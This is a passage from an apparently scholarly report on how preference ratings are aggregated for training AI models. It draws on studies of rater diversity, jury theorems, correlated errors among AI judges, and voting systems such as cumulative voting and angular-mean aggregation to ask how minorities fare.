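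*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) can be used to test how model rankings change when different people do the rating. Participants talked with 21 language models on subjects of their own choice, including values and controversies, and scored the answers. Rankings varied by region, with one model ranking seven places higher among participants in Africa than in the whole pool, and another ranking seven places lower among participants in Asia.

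In one experiment, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from samples matched to the US and UK census. They counted the model with the highest average score from a panel as that panel's choice, then checked how well it suited everyone else. Larger panels made fewer bad choices. Panels of men tended to choose models that suited other people less well than the models chosen by mixed panels.

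Panels of 100 White Americans made choices that scored higher on average across the whole population than those of representative panels of the same size, but left non-White people worse off. A plausible explanation is that a more uniform panel identifies the majority's favourite more consistently, and the majority dominates the average. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have had a reason to exclude the minority from the panel.

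The result supports including minorities, since excluding them had a downside. But it also suggests that inclusion guarantees little. A group that makes up 12% of the public would have 180 members in a perfectly representative pool of 1,500, and it would lose by 1,320 to 180 on a question that divided it from everyone else. The samples were also fairly small, at a few hundred people per country, so the results for subgroups are less certain than those for the whole.

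American participants would have picked the most popular model's answer only about 45% of the time when they saw it alongside answers from three randomly chosen models. A company that releases one model for everybody may therefore be following the preferences of the largest minority rather than a majority.

### Raters can't choose what nobody shows them

The Community Alignment study found a limit that changing who is recruited cannot remove. Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of five countries. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with a speech, and showed each person 20 of them. Each request came with four answers. Three were hand-picked, usually to represent two opposing values and a balance between them, and the fourth was the standard answer from one of Meta's Llama models.

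The analysis compared people's choices on two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from religion, family and authority to secular reasoning and individual choice, and the other from economic and physical security, called "survival" values, to self-expression. Choices varied widely on both scales within every country, but the five countries were much alike. For everyday requests like these, recruiting raters from five countries instead of one would add little variety in these values.

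The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models of the time and had another AI model judge where the answers fell. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers. They leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some moved towards tradition and security.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preferences. They calculated this by taking the lowest score of any model on each contrast and counting the people who scored at least that high on both contrasts. The figure measures where people's values lie, so it doesn't mean that 59% of people disliked the answers. It also leaves out every case in which someone picked the standard Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the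 standard answer often gave people a second secular or self-expressive option. Still, many people were evidently content with what a chatbot would have told them anyway. The finding that the models resemble one another more than people do is better supported than the 41% figure.

This similarity matters for training because models write the candidate answers. When the researchers sampled four answers in the usual way, on average 30% of the sets included an answer that stressed security and only 15% included a traditional one, so a rater with traditional views usually had no traditional answer to vote for.

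To see what training could learn from such sets, Zhang and colleagues took the requests from PRISM and used an AI judge in place of raters. The judge always favoured one value, for example by choosing the most traditional of the four answers. They trained two Llama models by four methods, then checked how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. A result of 50% means that training had no effect. These are the results for the larger model with DPO:

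| Value that the judge favoured | Four ordinary answers from one model | PRISM's answers, from 21 models | Four deliberately varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

The judge acted like a pool of raters who all agree. Its unanimous preference for traditional answers still barely changed the model when the candidates came from PRISM, because those candidates gave the judge so little to choose between. If unanimity has so little effect, adding more traditional raters to a mixed pool can hardly have more. Zhang and colleagues say that training failed on the ordinary candidates. This describes the traditional and secular results well but slightly overstates the failure for survival values, where one method reached 65% with PRISM's answers.

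The remedy was simple. The researchers asked one model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values", without saying which values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. In 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model, training on these sets worked better than training on either alternative. The test shows that varied candidates make a preference easier to learn, but the same judge chose the answers and graded the results, so we can't conclude that real users would like the trained model better.

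The Community Alignment dataset applies this method to real people. It has 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, and at least ten people rated responses to each of 2,582 requests. Developers can use it to see how opinion divides on the same question, which most earlier datasets don't allow. Varied candidate responses let a minority express its preference, but if a developer trains one model on the pooled results in the usual way, the majority can still outvote the minority every time.

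### How the developer handles disagreement

Finally, the outcome depends on what the developer does with the ratings. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compares the effect of these choices with the effect of who the raters are. In the study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany gave 27,375 ratings of answers to gender-related prompts. Many of the answers were offensive because they came from a model without safety filters. When several people rated the same answer, they disagreed about 85% of the time.

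Some of the disagreement followed group lines. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. These figures come from a regression on five-point ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not the average score. But people within each group also disagreed a lot. Agreement on toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. This supports Madison's argument, since divided groups are less likely to vote as blocs.

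Ali and colleagues then trained seven small and medium-sized models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. Those trained on liberal or White participants' ratings scored nearly 0.05 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings. Conservative and Black participants had given the higher ratings, and training changes a model less when raters are already satisfied with its answers.

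The method of combining the ratings had a larger effect. All of these models started from the same set of toxicity ratings:

| What the developer kept | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating, about three per answer, reduced toxicity 53% more than using only the majority rating. The extra training examples might explain part of the gain, but they probably aren't the main reason, because averaging the ratings did almost as well and also leaves only one per answer. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than yes-or-no ratings, perhaps because they partly record how strongly raters feel.

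Using the full set of ratings instead of majority votes made a difference of 0.084 in toxicity, more than twice the difference between training on women's and men's ratings. Lower toxicity is not the same as fair treatment of minorities, and an AI model did the scoring, although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The study also covered only two countries and one sensitive subject. Still, it suggests that a developer who recruits a varied pool but keeps only the majority's verdict loses much of the benefit of that variety.

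## When is a majority of raters likely to be right?

A majority of raters is likely to be right when the question has a correct answer, each rater is more likely than not to find it, and the raters don't tend to make the same mistakes. In that case, a developer who keeps only the majority's choice loses little, because most dissenting votes are errors. But people also use majority labels when these conditions may not hold. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts on social media, treats the majority vote of three workers as the true label even for hate speech and satire, and describes this as common practice for subjective tasks.

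### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for trusting majorities in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct however the group votes. Every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The voters are independent, so learning that one of them is right doesn't change the odds for the others. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

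For an odd number of voters n, the chance is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. This is the same calculation as for Madison's groups in the previous section, with correct votes in place of hostile groups.

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | The same, at 40% |
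|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Size helps only if p is above one half. If p is even slightly below, growth makes the group almost surely wrong.

The theorem also extends to more than two options. The most popular answer becomes reliable as long as each voter is more likely to pick the correct answer than any particular wrong one. For example, voters could pick the correct answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time.

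Pooling labels seems to remove some individual noise in practice. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), AI annotators agreed more closely with the majority label of three human coders than with individual coders. The average gain was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that individual coders made some mistakes the others didn't share, although a label can still be wrong when an AI agrees with it.

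### Shared mistakes limit the gain

Raters usually work alone, but this doesn't make them independent in Condorcet's sense. They read the same instructions and the same two answers, and many of them share a language and an education. A fluent, confident falsehood can mislead most of them at once. (Raters who hide their real views to fit in would also break the assumption.)

Suppose that in three quarters of the pairs the better answer also looks better, and each rater picks it 70% of the time. In the other quarter the worse answer looks better, and each rater is right only 30% of the time. Average accuracy is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, as in the table. A majority of three is right 64.2% of the time and a majority of eleven 71%, not far from the figures for independent raters. But a majority of 101 is right only 75% of the time, against 98% for independent raters, and a million raters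 would do no better, because the majority would pick the better-looking answer in every pair, including the quarter where it is worse.

When raters share evidence that could mislead them, the chance that their majority is right has a ceiling below certainty, however many raters are added. A developer who tested only panels of three would hardly notice this limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of Condorcet's theorem with such a ceiling as more realistic than the original, since voters nearly always share some evidence of this kind. Mill's warning that a confident majority can be wrong therefore applies to very large majorities too.

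### Panels of AI judges

Shared mistakes are a particular problem when developers replace human raters with AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether a panel of models from competing companies is varied enough to avoid them. Kohli gave nine models from seven families three sets of 1,000 questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct.

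Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated and converted the result into a number of independent votes, using a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

A panel of k judges is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. That is k votes when r is 0 and one vote when r is 1. On the first set of questions r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

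The panel of nine judges was right 72% of the time on those questions, whereas a panel with the same error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on the other two sets of questions the best judge beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Using models from different companies barely helped, since Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any two judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

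Human raters share mistakes too, but apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The comparison is rough, because the human figure comes from pooled labels that don't record which rater gave each one. It may also favour humans, because it took the human majority as the truth and so counted a model as wrong when it sided with a defensible minority reading.

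More accurate judges still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Ten judges built from five small open models were far less accurate, but their errors were less correlated, so their ten votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

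A panel of eleven strong and weak judges gave the most effective votes, equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. On RewardBench this mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%), but on a set of safety questions it was more accurate (71.3% against 68%). So the number of effective votes measures how much evidence the judges' agreement provides, but doesn't predict how often the panel will be right.

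When all the judges make the same mistake, the developer sees a unanimous label. Developers often keep only the examples on which most judges agree, and Hossain and colleagues point out that this filter lets shared errors into the training data. If the judges all misread an unfamiliar dialect, for example, no dissenting vote would reveal the mistake.

### Giving better raters more weight

Condorcet's theorem assumes that everyone is equally likely to be right. Suppose instead that three independent raters are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. Their majority is right 87.6% of the time, so the developer would do better to listen to the best rater alone.

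*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best weight for an independent rater who is right with probability p is the logarithm of the odds of being right, ln(p/(1 − p)). Raters who are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time therefore get weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. The first rater outweighs the other two combined, so that rater should decide every case. If the raters are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a plain majority vote is the best rule.

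Developers rarely have an answer key from which to calculate these accuracies. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that doesn't need one. It starts by treating the majority answers as correct and estimates how often each rater makes each kind of error. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the likely answers, giving reliable raters more influence, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

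This can work because agreement carries information about accuracy. Two independent raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, and with two options this means that

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

The three pairs of raters in the example would agree 74%, 58% and 56% of the time, so the left side is 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. The best rater is in the first two pairs, and 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which is the square of 2p₁ − 1. So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, and p₁ is 0.9.

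But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Raters who were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as raters who were right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. Because the data would look the same in both cases, the method has to assume that raters are mostly right. *Best-of-∞* (2025), a paper on combining AI answers, describes the Dawid–Skene model as assuming that the most frequent answer is the correct one.

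This assumption is dangerous for a persistent minority. Suppose six raters always prefer plain speaking and four always prefer tact. The Dawid–Skene method would estimate that the four are wrong nearly every time. It would give them negative weights, so their votes for the tactful answer would count as evidence for the plain one. A majority vote would at least count their votes for the answer they chose.

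The method has had mixed results in practice, even on factual questions. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) chose a plain majority vote for its panel of models, citing earlier studies in which majority voting did better with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. In Kohli's test, Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than majority voting on the first set of questions. At best, it recovered about a tenth of the accuracy the panel had lost to shared errors, which Dawid–Skene is not designed to detect.

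### When an informed minority should win

Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that can select the minority's answer in cases like this. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

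To see why this can work, suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know these figures but not which case is real, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, below nearly every prediction. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, and it wins with 40% of the vote.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, and 48% fewer on state capitals. The art questions included a case where the majority did worse than its individual members. The average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counted this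 shared knowledge once for every voter.

A developer could use the method by also asking raters to predict what share of them will call an answer offensive. Suppose an answer contains a slur that only 8 of 100 raters recognise. The 8 know the word is obscure and predict that 10% of raters will object, while the other 92 predict 1%. The average prediction is about 1.7%, and the method picks "offensive" because the actual share, 8%, is higher. The low threshold is a weakness, since a few careless clicks could have the same effect. A group could also rig the result by submitting falsely low predictions, although Prelec and colleagues describe a scoring system that rewards honest ones.

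The method seems less useful for panels of AI judges. Ai and colleagues proved that it has no advantage over majority voting when the judges' errors are independent and no judge does worse than chance. Its results also have no clear meaning for questions of taste. If 60% of raters preferred plain answers to tactful ones, but raters predicted on average that 65% would, the method would choose tactful answers merely because raters had misjudged one another.

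### What a rater's vote stands for

All these methods assume that there is something to be right about. Coyne argues that developers often leave this unclear, and distinguishes three roles that raters can have. They can extend the designers' judgment as the company's deputies, or exercise authority like a small legislature, as the first section described. They can also give evidence, either about a fact or about what the public thinks. A majority label means something different in each case:

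| Raters' role | Example | What a majority label means | Is agreement among raters a sign of quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The company would probably choose this | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this dose of medicine correct? | This is probably true | Yes |
| Evidence about public opinion | Is it offensive to repeat these song lyrics? | More people hold this view than the opposite one | No |
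| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on a political controversy? | The representatives have decided this | No |

Condorcet's theorem fits factual questions best. It can also apply when raters stand in for the designers, if "correct" means "what the designers would have chosen". InstructGPT worked roughly this way, so it made sense to select contractors who agreed with the researchers. But a majority of those contractors was likely to be right only about OpenAI's preferences.

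When raters report their own opinions, a large panel reliably finds the more common view, as the previous section showed. But the majority label hides everyone who disagrees, so Coyne recommends also keeping the percentage of raters who chose it. When raters have the authority to decide a question, their vote settles it, so there is no independent answer for them to find.

The rate at which raters agree can't show whether they disagree by mistake or because they want different things. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and they made independent errors at the same rate, each would have been right about 84% of the time, and a majority of three about 93%. But two randomly chosen contractors would also agree about 73% of the time if 84% of them always wanted one kind of answer and 16% always wanted the other. Removing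 the contractors who disagreed most would improve the labels if the disagreements were errors, but it would exclude a minority's preferences if the contractors wanted different things.

Raters may also not know whose standards to apply. InstructGPT's instructions called for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs, and Coyne points out that a contractor couldn't tell whether to use the company's standards, the community's or their own. If some contractors use the company's standards and others use their own, the majority label combines answers to different questions.

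### When several answers are acceptable

A question can also have more than one good answer. Malaysians might say their country became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a study of what choosing a single winning answer leaves out.

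Twenty Malaysians from a range of ethnic groups judged AI answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, and three raters marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 85 of the prompts, or 79%, a majority accepted at least two answers. The answer in position C had the most support for only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it for 73. Chua and colleagues note that if raters have to pick one answer, the data will always show a winner, even when people would have been happy with several.

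The 79% figure shows mainly that participants found most of the answers acceptable. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or about 65%. If each judgment had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had distinct points of view. For example, some accepted an answer about using Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and office habits, although another answer had more support.

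The study is also small. Its participants don't represent Malaysia, and three votes per prompt measure opinion only roughly. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a model. A reward model scores every answer, so an acceptable second choice can keep a high reward. That choice is more likely to disappear from the model's answers if the developer keeps only majority labels or trains the model very hard to maximise reward.

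### Is majority rule still the fairest when nobody is right?

Where there is no correct answer, a defender of majority labels can appeal to fairness instead. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way to decide between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always lets one changed vote break a tie. Requiring a two-thirds majority, for example, doesn't treat both options alike, because it favours the default. Majority rule also satisfies the most people. If 60% want plain answers and 40% want tact, always giving plain answers suits 60%. Giving each kind of answer in proportion to its votes suits only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average.

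These are good arguments when a group must make one decision for everyone, such as whether a courtyard becomes a car park or a garden. A chatbot can give different people different answers, and be plain with one person and tactful with another. Even the proportional lottery treats all voters alike and all answers alike, and it fails May's test only because the theorem covers rules that give a definite result. Satisfaction is eight percentage points lower under the lottery because the minority sometimes gets what it wants.

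Some questions need a single policy. A chatbot that refused a dangerous request only 60% of the time would help 78% of the people who asked three times. The case for majority rule is stronger on such questions, but May's theorem is about one vote at a time, so it doesn't address the complaint of a persistent minority. Coyne suggests that when a majority and a minority have very different preferences, raters' authority may call for giving groups extra weight.

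Fairness among raters also matters less if the raters had no right to decide for everyone else. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no such right. A group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed to be bound by their decisions. InstructGPT's contractors met neither condition.

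## What can be done for a minority that loses every vote?

A persistent minority can win a fair share of seats or decisions if the rules stop the majority from taking all of them. Reformers have tried such rules in elections since the nineteenth century, and researchers now propose similar ones for AI. An AI has an advantage over a legislature because it makes many decisions and can often give different people different answers. But someone still has to decide which people count as a group, and some groups want things they should not be given.

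### Taking turns

Majority rule is easiest to accept when today's losers may win next time. In *The Tyranny of the Majority*, a 1994 talk, the civil-rights lawyer and law professor Guinier argues that a majority treats the minority well when the two might soon change places, but that a permanent majority doesn't have this reason to do so. Guinier credits this argument to Madison, although *Federalist* 10 relies more on the difficulty of forming an oppressive majority than on the majority's fear of losing power.

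Guinier's main example is Phillips County, Arkansas, in the 1980s, where Black residents made up 53% of the population but 44% of the electorate. Candidates for county-wide office needed more than half the votes to win. A Black candidate could come first when several white candidates split the white vote, but then faced a run-off two weeks later against a single white opponent. No Black candidate had won a county-wide office that century. Sam Whitfield, a Black candidate who came first, testified that a defeated white rival had called him the best-qualified candidate but said that a white farmer couldn't support him publicly and stay in the county.

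Guinier's team challenged the run-off rule in court and lost, because the judge saw an attack on majority rule as an attack on democracy. Guinier thought a system that gave 56% of the electorate all the power year after year was hardly democratic.

A children's magazine showed six children choosing a game. Four wanted to play tag and two wanted hide-and-seek. Guinier asked her four-year-old son which game they would play, and he said both, starting with tag. His alternative gave the minority a turn while letting the majority go first.

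### Seats in proportion to votes

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill accepted that a minority must yield to a majority when a parliament votes. But he did not think this justified leaving the minority without any members, which he called "blotting out" the minority. In his view, equal democracy meant that a minority of voters would always have a minority of the representatives.

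Mill also showed that winner-take-all districts can fail the majority. Suppose every district elects its member by 51% to 49%, and the parliament then passes a law by 51% to 49%. The members in favour received the votes of only about 26% of the electorate (0.51 × 0.51). The other 74% either voted for losing candidates or elected members who opposed the law.

Mill favoured a remedy devised by Thomas Hare, an English lawyer. Hare's scheme divides the number of voters by the number of seats to get a quota, and any candidate who reaches the quota wins a seat, wherever the votes come from. With 100,000 voters and 100 seats, the quota is 1,000. If 1,000 people with a common cause are spread across 100 districts, ten in each, they lose everywhere when each district elects its own member, but under Hare's scheme they can elect a member together.

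Voters rank several candidates. Each vote counts for only one candidate, and it passes to the voter's next choice if the first can't reach the quota or has already filled it. Voters can therefore support an unusual candidate without much risk of wasting their vote, and they decide for themselves which group they belong to.

Hare's scheme guarantees a voice and not a victory. A group with 40% of the seats can still lose every vote in the chamber if the other 60% stay united. Guinier saw this happen to Black and Latino legislators. As Eisenberg (1994), in *The Millian Thoughts of Lani Guinier*, recounts, she proposed that some legislatures require more than a simple majority, so that the minority would have something to bargain with. (Such rules can also let a minority block everyone else, a problem for a later section.)

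### How cumulative voting works

Guinier preferred cumulative voting, which is simpler than Hare's system. Each voter has as many votes as there are seats and may give several or all of them to one candidate.

Suppose a town of 100 voters, with a lasting 60/40 division, elects five council members. Under bloc voting, each voter has five votes but can give each candidate only one. The majority's five candidates get 60 votes each and the minority's get 40, so the majority wins every seat. Under cumulative voting, each group can distribute its votes as it likes, and the minority has 200 votes to the majority's 300. The table shows what happens if the majority makes its best reply to the minority's distribution.

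| Minority candidates sharing the 200 votes | Votes for each | Majority's best reply | Seats the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4 candidates with 75 each | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 4 candidates with 75 each | 2 |
| 3 | 67 | 4 candidates with 75 each | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | 5 candidates with 60 each | 0 |

With two candidates, the minority is certain to win two seats. To take one of them, the majority would need four candidates with more than 100 votes each, but it has only 300. In general, a group can secure k of S seats if its share of the voters is above k/(S + 1). With five seats, a group needs more than a sixth of the voters to secure one seat and more than a third to secure two.

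The table also shows that the protection depends on organisation. A minority that backs too many candidates can win no seats, so someone has to tell supporters how to divide their votes. In return, the minority chooses which contests matter most to it. Guinier valued this because people can show how strongly they feel by piling their votes on one candidate.

### Cumulative voting in practice

The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 removed many of the barriers that kept Black southerners from voting. Eisenberg describes how some southern governments responded by replacing neighbourhood districts with town-wide or county-wide elections, so that Black residents could vote but not win. In a town that is 80% white and 20% Black, with five seats and voting along racial lines, white voters would almost certainly fill all five. Under cumulative voting, each voter has five votes and can give them all to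 one candidate. The Black voters could then secure one seat by backing the same candidate, since any group with more than a sixth of the voters can guarantee itself one of five seats.

The usual remedy was to draw some districts with Black majorities. Guinier objected that this uses where people live as a proxy for their interests and cuts minority voters off from possible allies elsewhere. Some places settled voting-rights claims with cumulative voting instead. Guinier reports that when Chilton County, Alabama, used it for the county commission and school board, Black voters and Republicans, both local minorities, elected candidates of their choice. Women won office for the first time in some North Carolina towns that used it. These examples come from an advocate of the system, so they show that it can work but not how often it does.

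Illinois tested cumulative voting for much longer, using it to elect its House of Representatives for more than a century, with three seats per district. According to Illinois Issues' *History of cumulative voting, 1870-1970*, the system was meant to reduce the regional divisions left by the Civil War, with Republicans controlling the north of the state and Democrats the south. In 1867, only five of the 25 Democrats in the House came from the north, compared with 36 of 67 after the first election under cumulative voting.

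Each party's share of seats in the Illinois House stayed close to its share of the vote. In 1928 the Republican candidate for president won 57% of the vote in Illinois. Republicans won 60% of the seats in the state House, but 79% of the state's seats in Congress, where each district elected one member.

Smaller parties gained little. In 1906 the Prohibition, Socialist and Labor parties together won 15% of the vote but less than 2% of the seats. With three seats per district, a party needs more than a quarter of the local vote to be sure of a seat, and these parties probably seldom had that much. The two large parties also learned to nominate just three candidates between them. From 1916 to 1934, voters had no choice in 55% of House contests.

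Illinois voters abolished cumulative voting in 1980. Ballotpedia's *Illinois Reduce Size of House of Representatives and Eliminate Cumulative Voting Initiative* records that 68.7% voted in favour, but the same measure cut the House from 177 members to 118 after an unpopular pay rise, so the result isn't a clear measure of opposition to cumulative voting.

Everson found in *The Cutback at 10* (1991) that Black people and women kept or increased their share of the smaller House, although opponents had warned that both groups would be less well represented. The number of Black members stayed at about 14, so their share rose from about 8% to about 12%. The number of women fell from 25 to about 20, but their share held steady or rose slightly. The change nearly eliminated the Chicago Republicans and suburban Democrats who had belonged to the minority party in their districts and voted more independently.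 Cumulative voting had mattered most to minorities spread thinly across many districts, because minority voters who live close together can often win a district of their own.

### When an AI applies one rule to every case

An election can divide seats among groups, but a developer usually trains one model and applies it to millions of cases. So the natural measure of fairness is the share of disputed cases that each group wins. By this standard, called proportionality in this report, a group that makes up 40% of people should win about 40% of the disputed cases. This is more demanding than Mill's standard, since he wanted such a minority to hold 40% of the seats but expected it to lose the votes.

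In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton tested a popular method against this standard. The Moral Machine was an online project that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. In 2018 Noothigattu and colleagues proposed describing each participant by a preference vector, a list of weights on features such as the number of passengers or the age of pedestrians. The car would average everyone's vectors and choose the option that scored highest under the average.

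Feffer and colleagues simplified this to two groups, each with no internal disagreement. Only the direction of a group's vector affects the group's choices, so the angle between the two vectors measures how much the groups disagree. They agree on everything at 0 degrees and on nothing at 180 degrees. If the options differ in random directions, groups whose vectors are 90 degrees apart disagree on about half the cases, since 90 is half of 180.

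Suppose the groups are 60% and 40% of the population, and their vectors are 170 degrees apart. If the majority's vector points along the horizontal axis, the average has these coordinates:

horizontal: 0.6 + 0.4 × cos 170° = 0.206

vertical: 0.4 × sin 170° = 0.069

The two vectors are 170 degrees apart and nearly cancel, so this average points only 18.6 degrees away from the majority's vector. The minority therefore wins about 11% of the disputed cases (18.6 out of 170).

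The calculation for other angles shows that the minority does worst when the disagreement is greatest:

| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Share of disputed cases the 40% win under averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 39.8% |
| 90° | 50% | 37.4% |
| 150° | 83% | 25.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 11.0% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

Averaging preferences fails the people with the most to lose. It is close to fair when groups differ only mildly, which is probably why it seems reasonable.

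### When people exaggerate

These results assume that everyone reports their preferences honestly, but a group can do better by misreporting them. Take the 60/40 population again, with vectors at right angles. If everyone is honest, the minority wins 37% of the disputed cases. But if the majority reports a vector tilted about 42 degrees from its true one, away from the minority's, the tilt cancels the minority's effect and the average points exactly where the majority wanted. The minority can't do better than its honest report, so it wins none of the disputed cases.

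A pure-strategy equilibrium is a set of definite reports from which nobody gains by changing their own. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every disputed case in any such equilibrium. No such equilibrium exists when the groups are close in size and have nearly opposite preferences. In a 60/40 population, this happens when the angle between their preferences exceeds about 138 degrees, and at least one group then always has a reason to change its report.

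Members of a group wouldn't need to conspire, but they would need to know roughly the direction of the average and the size of each group. People who rate chatbot answers usually know neither, and they compare answers instead of reporting weights. The danger is more realistic where organised groups help design a system and can see its results.

Feffer and colleagues considered two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their two-group model, but the majority then wins everything even when everyone is honest. Letting a randomly chosen person decide also removes that incentive, and it gives the minority its 40% on average. The objection is that it leaves too much to chance. A car that picked a new person for each crash might save the passengers one day and the pedestrians the next in identical circumstances, and its choices would not reflect which cases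 mattered most to whom.

### The angular mean

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, found a fixed rule that avoids both the lottery and the majority's near-total control. Their rule, the angular mean, averages directions instead of coordinates. It chooses the vector that minimizes the sum of squared angles to the groups' vectors, with each squared angle weighted by the group's size.

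For the groups 170 degrees apart, this means finding the angle x from the majority's vector that minimises

0.6 × x² + 0.4 × (170 − x)²

The angle is x = 0.4 × 170 = 68 degrees, so the minority wins 68/170, or 40%, of the disputed cases, compared with 11% under ordinary averaging. With two groups, the minority's share of wins matches its share of the population at any angle, because the rule divides the angle between the groups in proportion to their size.

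The minority also tends to win the cases that matter more to it than to the majority. In this example, it wins only where the gap between the two options is larger on its own scale than on the majority's, assuming everyone's weights have the same overall size. A lottery would give it the same number of wins, regardless of what was at stake in each case.

Baharav and colleagues proved that, for any number of groups, each group agrees with the resulting rankings on at least its own share of all pairs of options. The proof assumes spherical symmetry, meaning that the options are equally likely to differ in any direction. Real cases may be less evenly spread, and if nearly all the dilemmas a car met were ones that the rule settles in the majority's favour, the minority could lose almost every time. In the researchers' tests with less evenly spread cases, the rule remained proportional.

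The guarantee also applies only over the long run. Suppose a food charity ranks recipients in batches, and two groups have opposite preferences. If the recipients in a batch differ in only one respect, such as distance, any ranking by fixed weights follows one group completely and ignores the other. Baharav and colleagues proved that for any batch size of three or more, there are populations in which no fixed set of weights can give every group its full share batch by batch. The shortfall shrinks as batches grow.

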